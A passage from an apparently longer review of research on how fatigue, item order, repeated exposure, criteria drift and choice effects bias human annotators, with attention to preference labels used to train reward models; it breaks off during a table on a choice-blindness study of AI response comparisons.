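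Labeling projects often last much longer than one session. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three university students who classified the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students labeled seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, measured with a version of kappa that is 1 when labelers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

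The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot.

Runs also lengthen when a labeler uses one label more often, even if they label carefully. In the final dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. A labeler who used the labels in these proportions on randomly ordered tweets would produce runs averaging 1.6 tweets. With 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the average would be about 1.9. A change in the mix of tweets or a growing habit of calling doubtful tweets neutral could therefore explain the increase.

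The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady, which looks like an effect of practice. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had leveled off. The students also worked no faster on tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

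Agreement depended much more on how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. They add that deadlines and exams spread the students' later work over more days. Tiredness from labeling does not explain the table well, because if all three students go through a batch in the same order, each has labeled the same number of tweets before reaching a given one, no matter when the others reach it.

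Working together would explain it better. People who start at different times should seldom reach the same tweet within a minute of each other, and gaps of 1 to 60 minutes should be much more common. Instead, gaps of less than a minute were more than seven times as common as those longer gaps. The students probably started at the same time and kept pace for long stretches, so they could have discussed the hard tweets. Agreement of 0.98 is also remarkably high given that, as the researchers point out, the line between negative and neutral is often unclear in Setswana political commentary.

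The paper says the students worked independently, without access to each other's labels, but it does not test whether they talked. If they did, their conversations inflated the early agreement, and part of the decline is a return to the level three people reach when they label separately. Comparing the batches cannot show whether this happened, because the average gap was under a day in the first two and over 20 days in the last.

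Agreement between people measures change in one person only indirectly. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had the same people label the same texts before and after a long stretch of work. The 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, educators, parents and adolescents. They identified which of 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, appeared in dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week.

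The second time, the annotators showed signs of both practice and fatigue. Their median time per dialogue fell from 5.5 to 4.7 minutes, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. But their scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6. They reported more effort and frustration, and rated their own performance lower.

Annotators changed many of their labels between rounds. Agreement between each annotator's first and second labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The number of technique labels was almost the same in both rounds, at 1,821 and 1,816, but annotators kept only about 65% of their original ones. Some changes went mostly one way, as expected under drift. Labels for the technique "liking" fell by 25%, and those for "labeling" rose by 46%. Agreement between different annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327,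 so they did not clearly converge on a shared standard.

Experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue in the second round, up from 2.28 in the first, while the number for non-experts hardly changed. The experts' extra work is evidence against fatigue as the main influence on them.

Markiewicz and colleagues tested which labels were more useful by giving a language model 30 labeled dialogues as examples and asking it to label new ones. The overlap between the model's labels and human labels was 0.536 when the examples carried second-round labels and 0.521 when they carried first-round labels. The researchers take this as a sign that the second-round labels were of higher quality. But annotators had a calibration session right after the first round, which answered their questions without discussing any dialogue from the dataset. The second-round labels and the test labels,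 which came from the middle weeks of the project, were both made after this session. They may therefore match better because they share the same conventions, even if the second-round labels are no more accurate. The session also makes it hard to attribute the other changes to practice alone.

### Repeated choices

Economists have data that are more like the comparisons used to train a reward model. In a stated choice survey, a respondent chooses repeatedly between described options, such as a fast road with a toll and a slow road without one. Analysts usually fit a logit model, in which an option's reward is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as time and cost. For two options, this model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model.

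Analysts can test for fatigue by estimating the consistency β separately for each choice in the sequence, with its value for the first choice set to 1. If respondents tire or get bored, β should fall as the survey goes on, and if they learn the task, it should rise. A change in β does not change the weight of time relative to cost, so analysts can distinguish it from a change in what respondents care about.

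Many researchers worry about fatigue because of a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, in which respondents became significantly less consistent over as many as 16 choices. Daly later re-examined the question with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012), using five travel surveys in which respondents made 8 to 16 choices. Each respondent saw the questions in a different random order, so hard questions did not always come late. The researchers doubt that most earlier studies did this.

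Consistency did not clearly decline in any of the five surveys, and it rose in some samples. The result also held in models that allowed for differences in how much respondents value time and money.

In a Danish survey, so many respondents picked the option on the left in the first question that travel time had no statistically significant effect on their choices. This habit then faded quickly, which made consistency among people who were not commuting seem to drop sharply after the first choice. The drop could be mistaken for sudden fatigue, and an analyst would have missed its cause without a separate term in the model for the left-hand option.

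In several samples the weights shifted too, as respondents became more sensitive to tolls or travel time during the survey. Hess and colleagues link this to economist Charles Plott's suggestion that people discover their preferences through practice. If he is right, the later choices are a better guide to what respondents want. When labelers train a reward model, the rewards behind their choices could likewise change during a session even if they choose just as consistently throughout.

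The surveys provide little evidence about a full day of labeling, because sixteen choices between short lists of attributes take far less reading than hours of comparing long responses. Hess and colleagues review one earlier study in which respondents learned over the first nine choices and then tired, and another, with 96 choices, that suggested a similar pattern. An average over the whole survey could hide this pattern.

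Fatigue may also depend on how people take a survey. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, compared mail and online responses to questions about high-speed internet service. Mail respondents stayed consistent throughout, while the quality of the online answers declined. The online group is closer to most labelers, who work on a screen, but people who choose to answer online may differ from those who answer by mail.

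Few studies measure fatigue in labelers who compare AI outputs. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when labelers simply chose between two responses. It fell by 0.03 per hour with Du's method, in which labelers use sliders to express support and opposition. Each group had only five labelers, and the paper does not define its measure of quality, so these figures are weak evidence.

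Du also had labelers repeat 10% of their comparisons after a week, and those making simple choices agreed with themselves 73% of the time. A labeler whose preferences never shifted would have the same agreement rate if they had an 84% chance of choosing a particular response each time they saw the comparison.

### When the order of cases imitates fatigue

A trend in judgments over a session is evidence about the person only if the early and late cases are alike. This can be hard to establish, as it was in a study of Israeli parole hearings.

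*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by judges whose day was divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that mental fatigue led judges to make the easier decision, which was to refuse parole and leave things as they were.

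Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings had told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and these prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway. The original researchers replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation.

Even a random order would not have been enough. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to eat on time may leave a case that looks long until after the break. Long cases, which more often end in favorable rulings, then move from the end of one session to the start of the next.

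Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires but starts only cases short enough to finish before the session ends. With five minutes left, 12% of the favorable cases are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favorable ruling, only about 13% of those heard in that slot will get one. The simulated decline in favorable rulings was about as large as the real one.

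The simulation shows only that planning could produce the pattern. The original researchers maintain that judges knew nothing about the next case. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same parole setting and found a smaller decline, with the rate of parole falling from 60% to around 30% across 804 rulings. The decline held when they accounted for lawyers, and they found little sign that planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so the new data are not a fully independent check. The data suggest that the position of a case has some effect, but much less than the drop to zero in the original study.

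Labeling projects can create the same illusion. If labelers are allowed to skip items, they may pass over long responses near the end of a shift, so the comparisons they complete then would involve mostly short ones. The share of choices that favor the more detailed response could then change even though no labeler's preference has. The same could happen if careful labelers tend to stop early, because the others would make most of the late comparisons.

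*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of loan decisions by bank credit officers, shows how to avoid mistaking differences between cases for fatigue. An electronic system, not the officers, determined the order of applications. The researchers also checked whether the time of day predicted which loans customers repaid, because a link would have suggested that riskier applications arrived at particular hours.

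## The order in which items are shown

A random order keeps hard cases from clustering at one end of a session, but the order a labeler gets can still affect their answers. Their choice in a comparison may depend on which response is on the left, when the comparison appears in the session, and which comparison, if any, came just before it.

Economists who study repeated choices distinguish position-dependent effects, which depend on how many items came earlier, from precedent-dependent effects, which depend on which items they were. Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states*. B comes second in both A-B-C and C-B-A, but it follows A in the first sequence and C in the second. If people evaluate B differently in the two sequences, its position cannot be the reason.

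Fatigue and practice are mainly position effects, while precedent effects are often path-dependent as well.

In *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) looked for both kinds of effect in a large survey where people chose repeatedly between improvements to their tap water. They found robust evidence that order changed the answers. Telling respondents about the choices in advance altered the pattern but did not remove it. Day and Pinto Prades (2010) had already found in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* that the particular order of the tasks matters, as well as each task's position.

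### Left and right within a pair

Bing's data include direct comparisons as well as ratings. In one test by Thomas and colleagues, 1,000 untrained judges chose between two pages of search results that differed only in background color. One was white and the other a bright green that made the text hard to read. The judges chose the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% of the time when it was on the right.

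In the earlier formula with a side bias b, these figures correspond to a b of 0.29 and a reward for the green page 1.04 below that of the white one. The same figures could also arise if nobody preferred the green page, but 32% of the judges clicked on the left and 21% on the right regardless of what was there, and only the other 47% compared the pages. The two explanations differ most when one response is far better. Under the formula, a large enough reward difference overwhelms the bias, but judges who click without looking will still choose the worse response whenever it is on the side they click.

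Experienced judges showed a much smaller bias. They gave over 50,000 preferences on about 5,000 pairs of result pages. Each page appeared on the left half the time, and the page on the left gained about 2%. Thomas and colleagues consider this too small to matter when the pages are very different, but important when a developer is testing a minor change.

People who read from left to right usually see the left response first, so a bias toward the left may actually be a bias toward whatever they see first. Carney and Banaji (2012) report in *First Is Best* that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items that appeared in quick succession. Labelers spend much longer comparing two long responses, so the effect may be weaker for them.

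### Contrast and assimilation

An earlier item can shift the judgment of a later one in either direction. Under contrast, a good item raises the standard and makes the next one look worse, while a bad item makes the next one look better. Under assimilation, the labeler starts from the last score and adjusts it too little, so an item looks better after a good one and worse after a bad one.

Once an analyst controls for item quality, successive scores should be negatively correlated under contrast and positively correlated under assimilation. If both effects occur, they partly cancel, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that labelers ignore what they have just seen.

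When a labeler compares two responses, a shift that applies equally to both cancels out. But the preceding pair can still matter if it changes what the labeler looks for. A labeler who has just caught a bad factual error may check facts more carefully in the next pair, so accuracy will count for more relative to style.

Contrast can also occur within a pair, when reading one response exaggerates its difference from the other. Suppose A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's, so the labeler chooses A 75% of the time. If contrast widens the gap by 20%, to 1.32, the labeler chooses A 79% of the time. If assimilation shrinks it by 20%, the labeler chooses A 71% of the time. Either way, the choices look as if the labeler's consistency β had changed.

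### Correlations between successive labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested for carryover between single items in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label and from a reference label for the current item:

y(t) = a + ρ · y(t − 1) + c · g(t) + noise

Here y(t) is the worker's label for the item in position t, and g(t) is the reference label, which came from experts or, for translations, from the average of many workers' labels. If workers respond only to the current item, ρ is zero. For binary labels, the researchers used logistic regression, so ρ is a change in log-odds. The table shows the results for the workers they classed as good.

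| Task | Type of label | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | Two options | −0.169 |
| Which of two events came first? | Two options | −0.567 |
| How strong is each emotion in a headline? | Numerical scale | −0.01 (not significant) |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 100-point scale | +0.030 |

In the task about events, a worker with a 50% chance of giving an answer after its opposite would have only a 36% chance of repeating it. Contrast is an unlikely cause, because neither answer is better than the other. A more natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that random outcomes will alternate more than they do.

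The headlines may have shown no effect because workers rated each one on seven scales, which put six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion.

For translations, the positive ρ suggests assimilation. Among good workers, the effect faded over a batch, with ρ falling from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still calibrating their use of the scale early on. Among workers who failed the quality checks, ρ was 0.192 overall and did not decline.

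A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a highly rated translation than after a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced this gap to 0.12, because everyone who worked on a batch saw its translations in the same order.

A ρ of 0.030 alone would produce a gap of only about 0.07. Some of the rest may be due to chance, if good translations happened to follow good ones. Workers may also have drifted slowly between generous and severe scoring, which would make neighboring scores similar, as assimilation does, even if no item influenced the next.

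Mathur and colleagues don't expect these effects to change the rankings of whole translation systems, because the order of the systems was random. But they warn that the scores of individual translations remain biased, which is a problem for anyone who trains an automatic metric on them. Developers train reward models on individual judgments in much the same way.

Both effects can appear in one task. In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) asked workers to rate the emotion in computer-generated faces. Some workers saw neutral faces after two to four happy faces, and others saw the same neutral faces after sad or angry ones. Depending on how many faces came first, 50% to 58% of the neutral faces received a higher average rating after happy faces (assimilation), and 31% to 43% received a lower one (contrast). Some faces consistently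 showed contrast. With about ten ratings per condition, the difference was not statistically significant for any single face, so the evidence for either effect is weak.

### One earlier item or many

Thomas and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in over 300,000 ratings of web pages by almost 600 Bing judges. They grouped the later ratings in each session by the session's first rating. When the first was "perfect", later "perfect" ratings were 47% more common than usual. Later ratings also matched the first more often than usual when it was "bad" (by 9%), "good" (7%) or "excellent" (5%), but 7% less often when it was "fair".

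The second rating in a session was the most likely to match the first, and the rate of matches then declined until it reached chance some time after the tenth. This decline points to a temporary cause, which could be the pull of the first rating or a passing mood that affected the first few. Stable differences between judges could also produce matches without any carryover, because judges vary widely in generosity and one who often says "perfect" is more likely to begin a session that way. But such differences would raise the rate equally throughout the session.

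Experiments that control the earlier items can separate these explanations, but two of them had results in opposite directions. In a 2013 experiment by Scholer and colleagues, which Thomas and colleagues summarize, judges first rated 20 documents of high, medium or low quality and then 28 more on the same topic. They gave the later documents lower ratings after a high-quality start and higher ratings after a low-quality one. This contrast effect totaled about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

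Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) found mostly assimilation in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*. They chose 400 Bing queries and a target page for each. One group of professional judges rated only the target pages, while two other groups first rated another page for the same query. Judges who had rated that page "good" or "perfect" were more likely to give the target the same label than judges who rated only the target. But judges who had rated the other page "bad" were less likely to call the target "bad", which is a contrast effect.

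The result for "good" is by far the strongest. The paper reports p-values of 0.003 for "bad" and 0.009 for "perfect", but these are the values for a chi-squared test with one degree of freedom. The test has two degrees of freedom because there are three labels, as the paper states, so the p-values should be about 0.012 and 0.034. The researchers also sorted the results by the judges' ratings of the earlier page, so some of the matches may come from judges who were generous to both pages.

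Shokouhi and colleagues argue that the two experiments are compatible. Twenty documents can change a judge's idea of how good documents on a topic usually are, which raises or lowers the judge's standard. A single document is unlikely to do that, but it may lead the judge to expect the next one to be similar. If so, both effects could occur at once, with a long run of good documents lowering the next rating and a good document immediately before raising it.

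This would explain the opposite directions, but not why a single "bad" page produced contrast. Thomas and colleagues mention another possibility, based on work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich: a judge starts from their earlier rating and adjusts it for the differences they notice. Differences that are small or hard to see would leave the new rating close to the old one, while obvious differences would lead to a larger adjustment. None of these studies varied both the long run of earlier items and the last item, so they can't show which explanation is right.

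### Decisions that avoid streaks

The gambler's fallacy can also affect professionals whose decisions have serious consequences. After several approvals, a refusal may seem due, so the decision-maker may lean towards one in a close case. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found negative dependence between successive decisions in three professions. The figures in the table come from a 2015 presentation of the same research.

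| Decision | Change after a positive decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US judge grants asylum | −3.3 percentage points | Similar cases on the same day, without the most one-sided judges |
| Indian loan officer approves an application | −8.1 points | Officers whose pay did not depend on accuracy |
| Baseball umpire calls a strike | −1.5 points | Consecutive pitches |

The figures above cover only some of the decisions. Across all 150,357 asylum decisions, the drop was only 0.5 percentage points. Among loan officers whose pay depended on accuracy, the change was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. Umpires were 3.5 points less likely to call a strike right after calling one when the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone, but only 0.2 points less likely when the correct call was obvious.

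In the loan experiment, each session had six loans in random order, four that had been repaid and two that had not. The chance that the next loan was good was therefore three in five after a good loan and four in five after a bad one. An officer who judged every loan correctly would thus be 20 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after an approval than after a rejection, without committing any fallacy. But when Chen and colleagues controlled for the quality of the current loan, the drop in the approval rate after an approval shrank only from 8.1 to 7.1 points.

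They also checked for contrast by adding the quality of the previous case to the analysis. If a strong case raised the standard, the next applicant should have done worse, even when the previous decision was the same. They found no such effect, which suggests that decision-makers reacted to their previous decision, not to the previous case's quality. Even so, they write in the 2016 paper that they cannot completely rule out contrast.

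In comparisons of AI outputs, a labeler who has chosen the left response several times may similarly feel that the right one is due. If responses are assigned to sides at random, this feeling would act like a side bias b that changes from one comparison to the next.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Earlier answers can also constrain later ones. Pinto-Prades and colleagues asked 1,197 people in Spain to value health problems by choosing between 20 years with the problem and fewer years in full health. Respondents valued a condition lower after a milder one and higher after a more severe one.

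The researchers propose two causes. One is contrast, which changes how severe a condition seems. The other is that people have only a rough idea of their own values but want their answers to be consistent, so an earlier answer can limit a later one even when their preferences have not changed. Suppose a respondent would accept any value from 0.50 to 0.60 for one condition and from 0.45 to 0.55 for a slightly worse one. If they answer 0.52 for the first, they have to stay below 0.52 for the second. The middle of the remaining range is 0.48, whereas it would have been 0.50 if they had valued the worse condition first.

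Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec named a related pattern "coherent arbitrariness" in 2003. An arbitrary first value sets the level, and later answers are consistent with it. Someone who saw only the later answers would see orderly preferences and couldn't tell that a different first value would have led to different answers.

The same could happen with standards for AI outputs. Imagine two labelers who have no settled view on how long a response should be. One starts with a request for a recipe, where the detailed response is clearly better, and the other with a yes-or-no question, where the brief response is clearly better. If each keeps the same preference on later pairs, the first will keep choosing long responses and the second short ones. Each may give the same answer every time a comparison is repeated, and each labeler's log-odds may sum to zero around every circle.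 The reward model would then learn large reward differences from each of them, although they might have had the opposite preferences if their first pairs had been swapped.

Consistency within a session therefore shows that the labeler applied a stable standard while working, but it doesn't prove that the preference existed before the session. To find out where the standard came from, researchers would need to give similar labelers different starting items, or retest the same labeler after the influence of the first session had faded.

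Repetition can make people more consistent. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found that people who chose repeatedly between gambles came to agree more with their own earlier choices, but did not get closer to choosing the gambles with the highest average payoff. Keeping the trials in the same order had no effect, which is evidence against order as a major source of inconsistency, at least for choices between gambles.

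### Successive comparisons of AI outputs

None of these studies tested whether one comparison of AI outputs changes the answer to the next. Mathur and colleagues studied machine translations, but workers scored them one at a time. The survey respondents made choices, but about improvements in tap water or years of health. Bing's judges compared pages of search results, but those tests measured only the effect of which side a page appeared on.

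The ratings show both contrast and assimilation, so even the direction of any carryover is unclear. Public preference datasets usually lack the record of earlier items that a direct test would need.

Some evidence suggests that the order of questions can affect a trained model. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used the tweets from the study by Beck and colleagues to train classifiers, which label single items. In two versions of the task, annotators answered separate questions about hate speech and offensive language for each tweet. They labeled 29.6% of tweets hateful when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful tweets and on other tweets) was 0.704 for classifiers trained on the first set of labels and 0.681 for those trained on the second.

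The researchers trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points, but used the same annotators' labels each time. Each version had a different group of about 180 people, so part of the gap may come from differences between the groups rather than the order of the questions.

Order may affect AI judges too. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) examines whether the quality of earlier documents changes how language models rate later ones in the same batch, as it did for people in the 2013 experiment.

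## Repeated exposure and the labeler's own earlier choices

A labeler who works on one project for weeks reads many responses with the same features, such as an opening compliment or a closing bulleted summary, and makes hundreds or thousands of choices between responses. Either the reading or the choosing could change what the labeler prefers. For example, a growing taste for one feature would raise the reward only of responses that have it, which would change the labeler's choices.

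### The mere-exposure effect

People often come to like things because they have seen them before. Psychologist Robert Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested this on 72 people who thought they were learning to pronounce Turkish words. Each person saw ten nonsense words between 1 and 25 times each. They then guessed how good the meaning of each word was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and did the same for two new words. Zajonc rotated the words, so a word that one person saw 25 times was new to someone else. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less.

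Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, because words might seem nicer once they are easier to pronounce. The effect appeared for every character but one. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 10 raises ratings about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking rises with repeated exposure at first but eventually falls. This pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. Some experiments find no effect at all. In one, described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and then rated those faces and 24 new ones. The results were substantial evidence against any effect of repetition on liking.

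The effect of repeated exposure may also depend on how often other items appear. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) showed people some items nine times. People liked these items more when the other items appeared less often, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. The researchers think that frequent items stand out from the rest. They also found that repetition makes evaluations more extreme, which they expect to offset the gain in liking for items people already dislike.

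Thomas and colleagues estimated how scores changed with repeated exposure in real labeling work at Bing, where judges rated single web pages instead of comparing them. Each earlier exposure to a page's website was associated with a score 0.5 points higher on the 100-point scale, so a page scored about 2 points higher if the judge was seeing its website for the fifth time instead of the first.

Scores also rise during a session, but this is unlikely to explain the effect of repeated exposure. Judges saw the same website in several sessions and in more or less random order, so the number of times they had already seen it had almost no correlation with time in the session (r = 0.02). Thomas and colleagues add that there is no reason for a website's pages to get better over time.

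But good websites may appear more often. Suppose one site always scores 80 and appears ten times, while another always scores 40 and appears once. The average score is 60 at first sight and 80 at later sights, although no judge has changed. Comparing scores within each website would avoid this problem, but Thomas and colleagues don't say whether they did this. Sights also accumulate over weeks, so a judge who slowly became more generous would seem to be responding to familiarity. And a judge who has checked a site four times may have learned that it is reliable, which is a good reason to score it higher.

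### Getting used to a model's style

If both responses in a comparison come from the same model, they usually share its habits, and any liking for those habits cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when labelers compare an old version of a model with a new one. Suppose the two versions are equally good, but labelers have spent weeks with the old one and its familiar style adds 0.3 to its reward. They will choose the old version 57% of the time. If they are tired of the style and it lowers the reward by 0.3 instead, they will choose it 43% of the time. In both cases, the developer would mistake the effect of what the labelers have read for a difference in quality.

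The laboratory results don't settle which of these is more likely, because the inverted U allows for both and experiments with nonsense words can't show how many long responses it takes to reach the peak. The logarithmic curve suggests most of the change comes early, so a person who has used chatbots for years may change little during a project. Mrkva and Van Boven's results suggest the mix of styles matters too, so a style that appears in nine out of ten responses might gain more appeal than one that appears in half of them.

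*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) leaves for future work a longer version of this process, in which a model's outputs may reshape the preferences that developers then use to train its successors. Wu's experiments could not address this because they tested each person only once.

### Criteria drift

Seeing more outputs can also change what a labeler looks for. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched people use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for checking a language model's outputs and asks the user to grade some outputs. The participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

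The drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's typical behavior. The evidence is qualitative and is about grading outputs rather than comparing them.

A new criterion could reverse a labeler's preference between two responses. Suppose response A is more thorough than response B but cites a paper that doesn't exist. A labeler who isn't looking for invented sources gives A a reward 0.8 higher and chooses it 69% of the time. Then the labeler notices an invented source in another response and starts to check for them. If this fault lowers A's reward by 2 points, the labeler now chooses A 23% of the time.

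This labeler probably disliked invented sources all along and hasn't changed their mind. The later labels are better informed, much as they would be after practice. It is more troubling when labelers reinterpret a criterion. If every response is wordy, they may come to read "concise" as "less wordy than usual", and the model's faults then lower the standard they hold it to.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts and lay users adapted and expanded their criteria after seeing outputs, and that language models that wrote criteria did something similar. The researchers ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to the outputs people happened to see. They worry more about the experts, who began with criteria based on professional knowledge, than about lay users, who may need examples to find out what they want.

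Criteria that a labeler tailors to one batch of outputs may not suit the next, which matters for a reward model trained on the labels. Criteria drift, in which labelers change their criteria as they see more outputs, is history-dependent by definition. It is path-dependent only if the order of the outputs affects the criteria the labeler ends up with, for example if the first few outputs fix what "concise" means.

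More recent tools for evaluating AI outputs are designed to account for criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps users derive scoring rules from outputs instead of asking for the rules in advance. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites Shankar and colleagues' observation that some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen.

### Whether choosing changes a preference

A labeler who has just chosen the shorter of two responses might come to value brevity more because of that choice. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change, and Jack Brehm first reported it in 1956. In his design, now called the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, which researchers call "spreading". The usual explanation is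 cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by deciding they like their choice more.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. This happens whenever ratings measure preferences with some error and preferences influence choices.

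Suppose a person's fixed values for two posters are 6.5 and 7.5, and each rating is equally likely to be half a point too high or half a point too low. In the first round, the person can easily rate the worse poster too high and the better one too low, giving both a 7. The researchers see a tie and ask for a choice, and the person picks the better poster 75% of the time. In the second round, the ratings still average 6.5 for the worse poster and 7.5 for the better one.

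| | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen poster | 7 | 0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 6.5 = 7.25 |
| Rejected poster | 7 | 0.75 × 6.5 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 6.75 |

The posters have moved half a point apart, but only because the choice revealed which one the person had probably underrated.

The problem also affects studies that record only choices. In a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. They chose the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers inferred that rejecting it had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen reply that 50% was the wrong benchmark. If a child chooses sticker A over B and is then offered B or C, three rankings are consistent with the first choice: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. Only the first puts B above C. If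 these rankings were equally likely and the children always chose the sticker they ranked higher, they would pick B a third of the time without any change in preference.

Comparisons of AI outputs have the same problem. A response that has lost once is probably worse than average, so it will tend to lose again even if its reward never changes. An analyst could mistake this pattern for an effect of the earlier choice.

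*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated participants with fixed preferences and found spreading after choices between items with equal ratings but hardly any after easy choices. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, so researchers had long taken it as support for the theory. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. The poster example doesn't depend on the theorem.

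Better designs separate the two explanations. Chen and Risen had a control group rate the items twice and choose only afterward, so the choice could not have influenced either rating. The control group's ratings spread apart too. In their first study, choosing before the second rating added no detectable effect. In the second, which made the choice more meaningful, it added a small effect (p = 0.06).

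Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, people thought they were choosing between vacation destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. They still raised their ratings of the destinations they believed they had picked. When a computer made the choice, their ratings did not change.

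Izuma and Murayama combined four results from corrected designs and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of conventional studies had estimated 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a newer meta-analysis that also covers corrected designs, reaches the conclusion in its title.

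Some experiments have found no evidence that merely choosing something makes it more desirable. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic (2021) ran a large preregistered one, on decisions under risk with real incentives, in *Does Choice Change Preferences?*. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2009) also found no evidence of the effect when participants were asked to compare the items directly.

The effect is therefore probably real in some settings, but small. It may be even smaller for labelers, who don't get to keep the response they choose and have little reason to regret rejecting the other one. They also rarely see the same response again, so their choices would affect later labels only if choosing a response made them like others with similar features more. Most of these experiments instead measured how much people liked the chosen item itself.

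### Choices that people did not make

Wu tested how firmly people hold to their choices between AI responses. The method comes from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly gave them the wrong one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

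Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants only one of the two responses on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four cases per person, it was the response they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Eleven of the 50 participants made all 18 objections. Wu used AI raters to sort the explanations by which response they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand.

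| Explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the response they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

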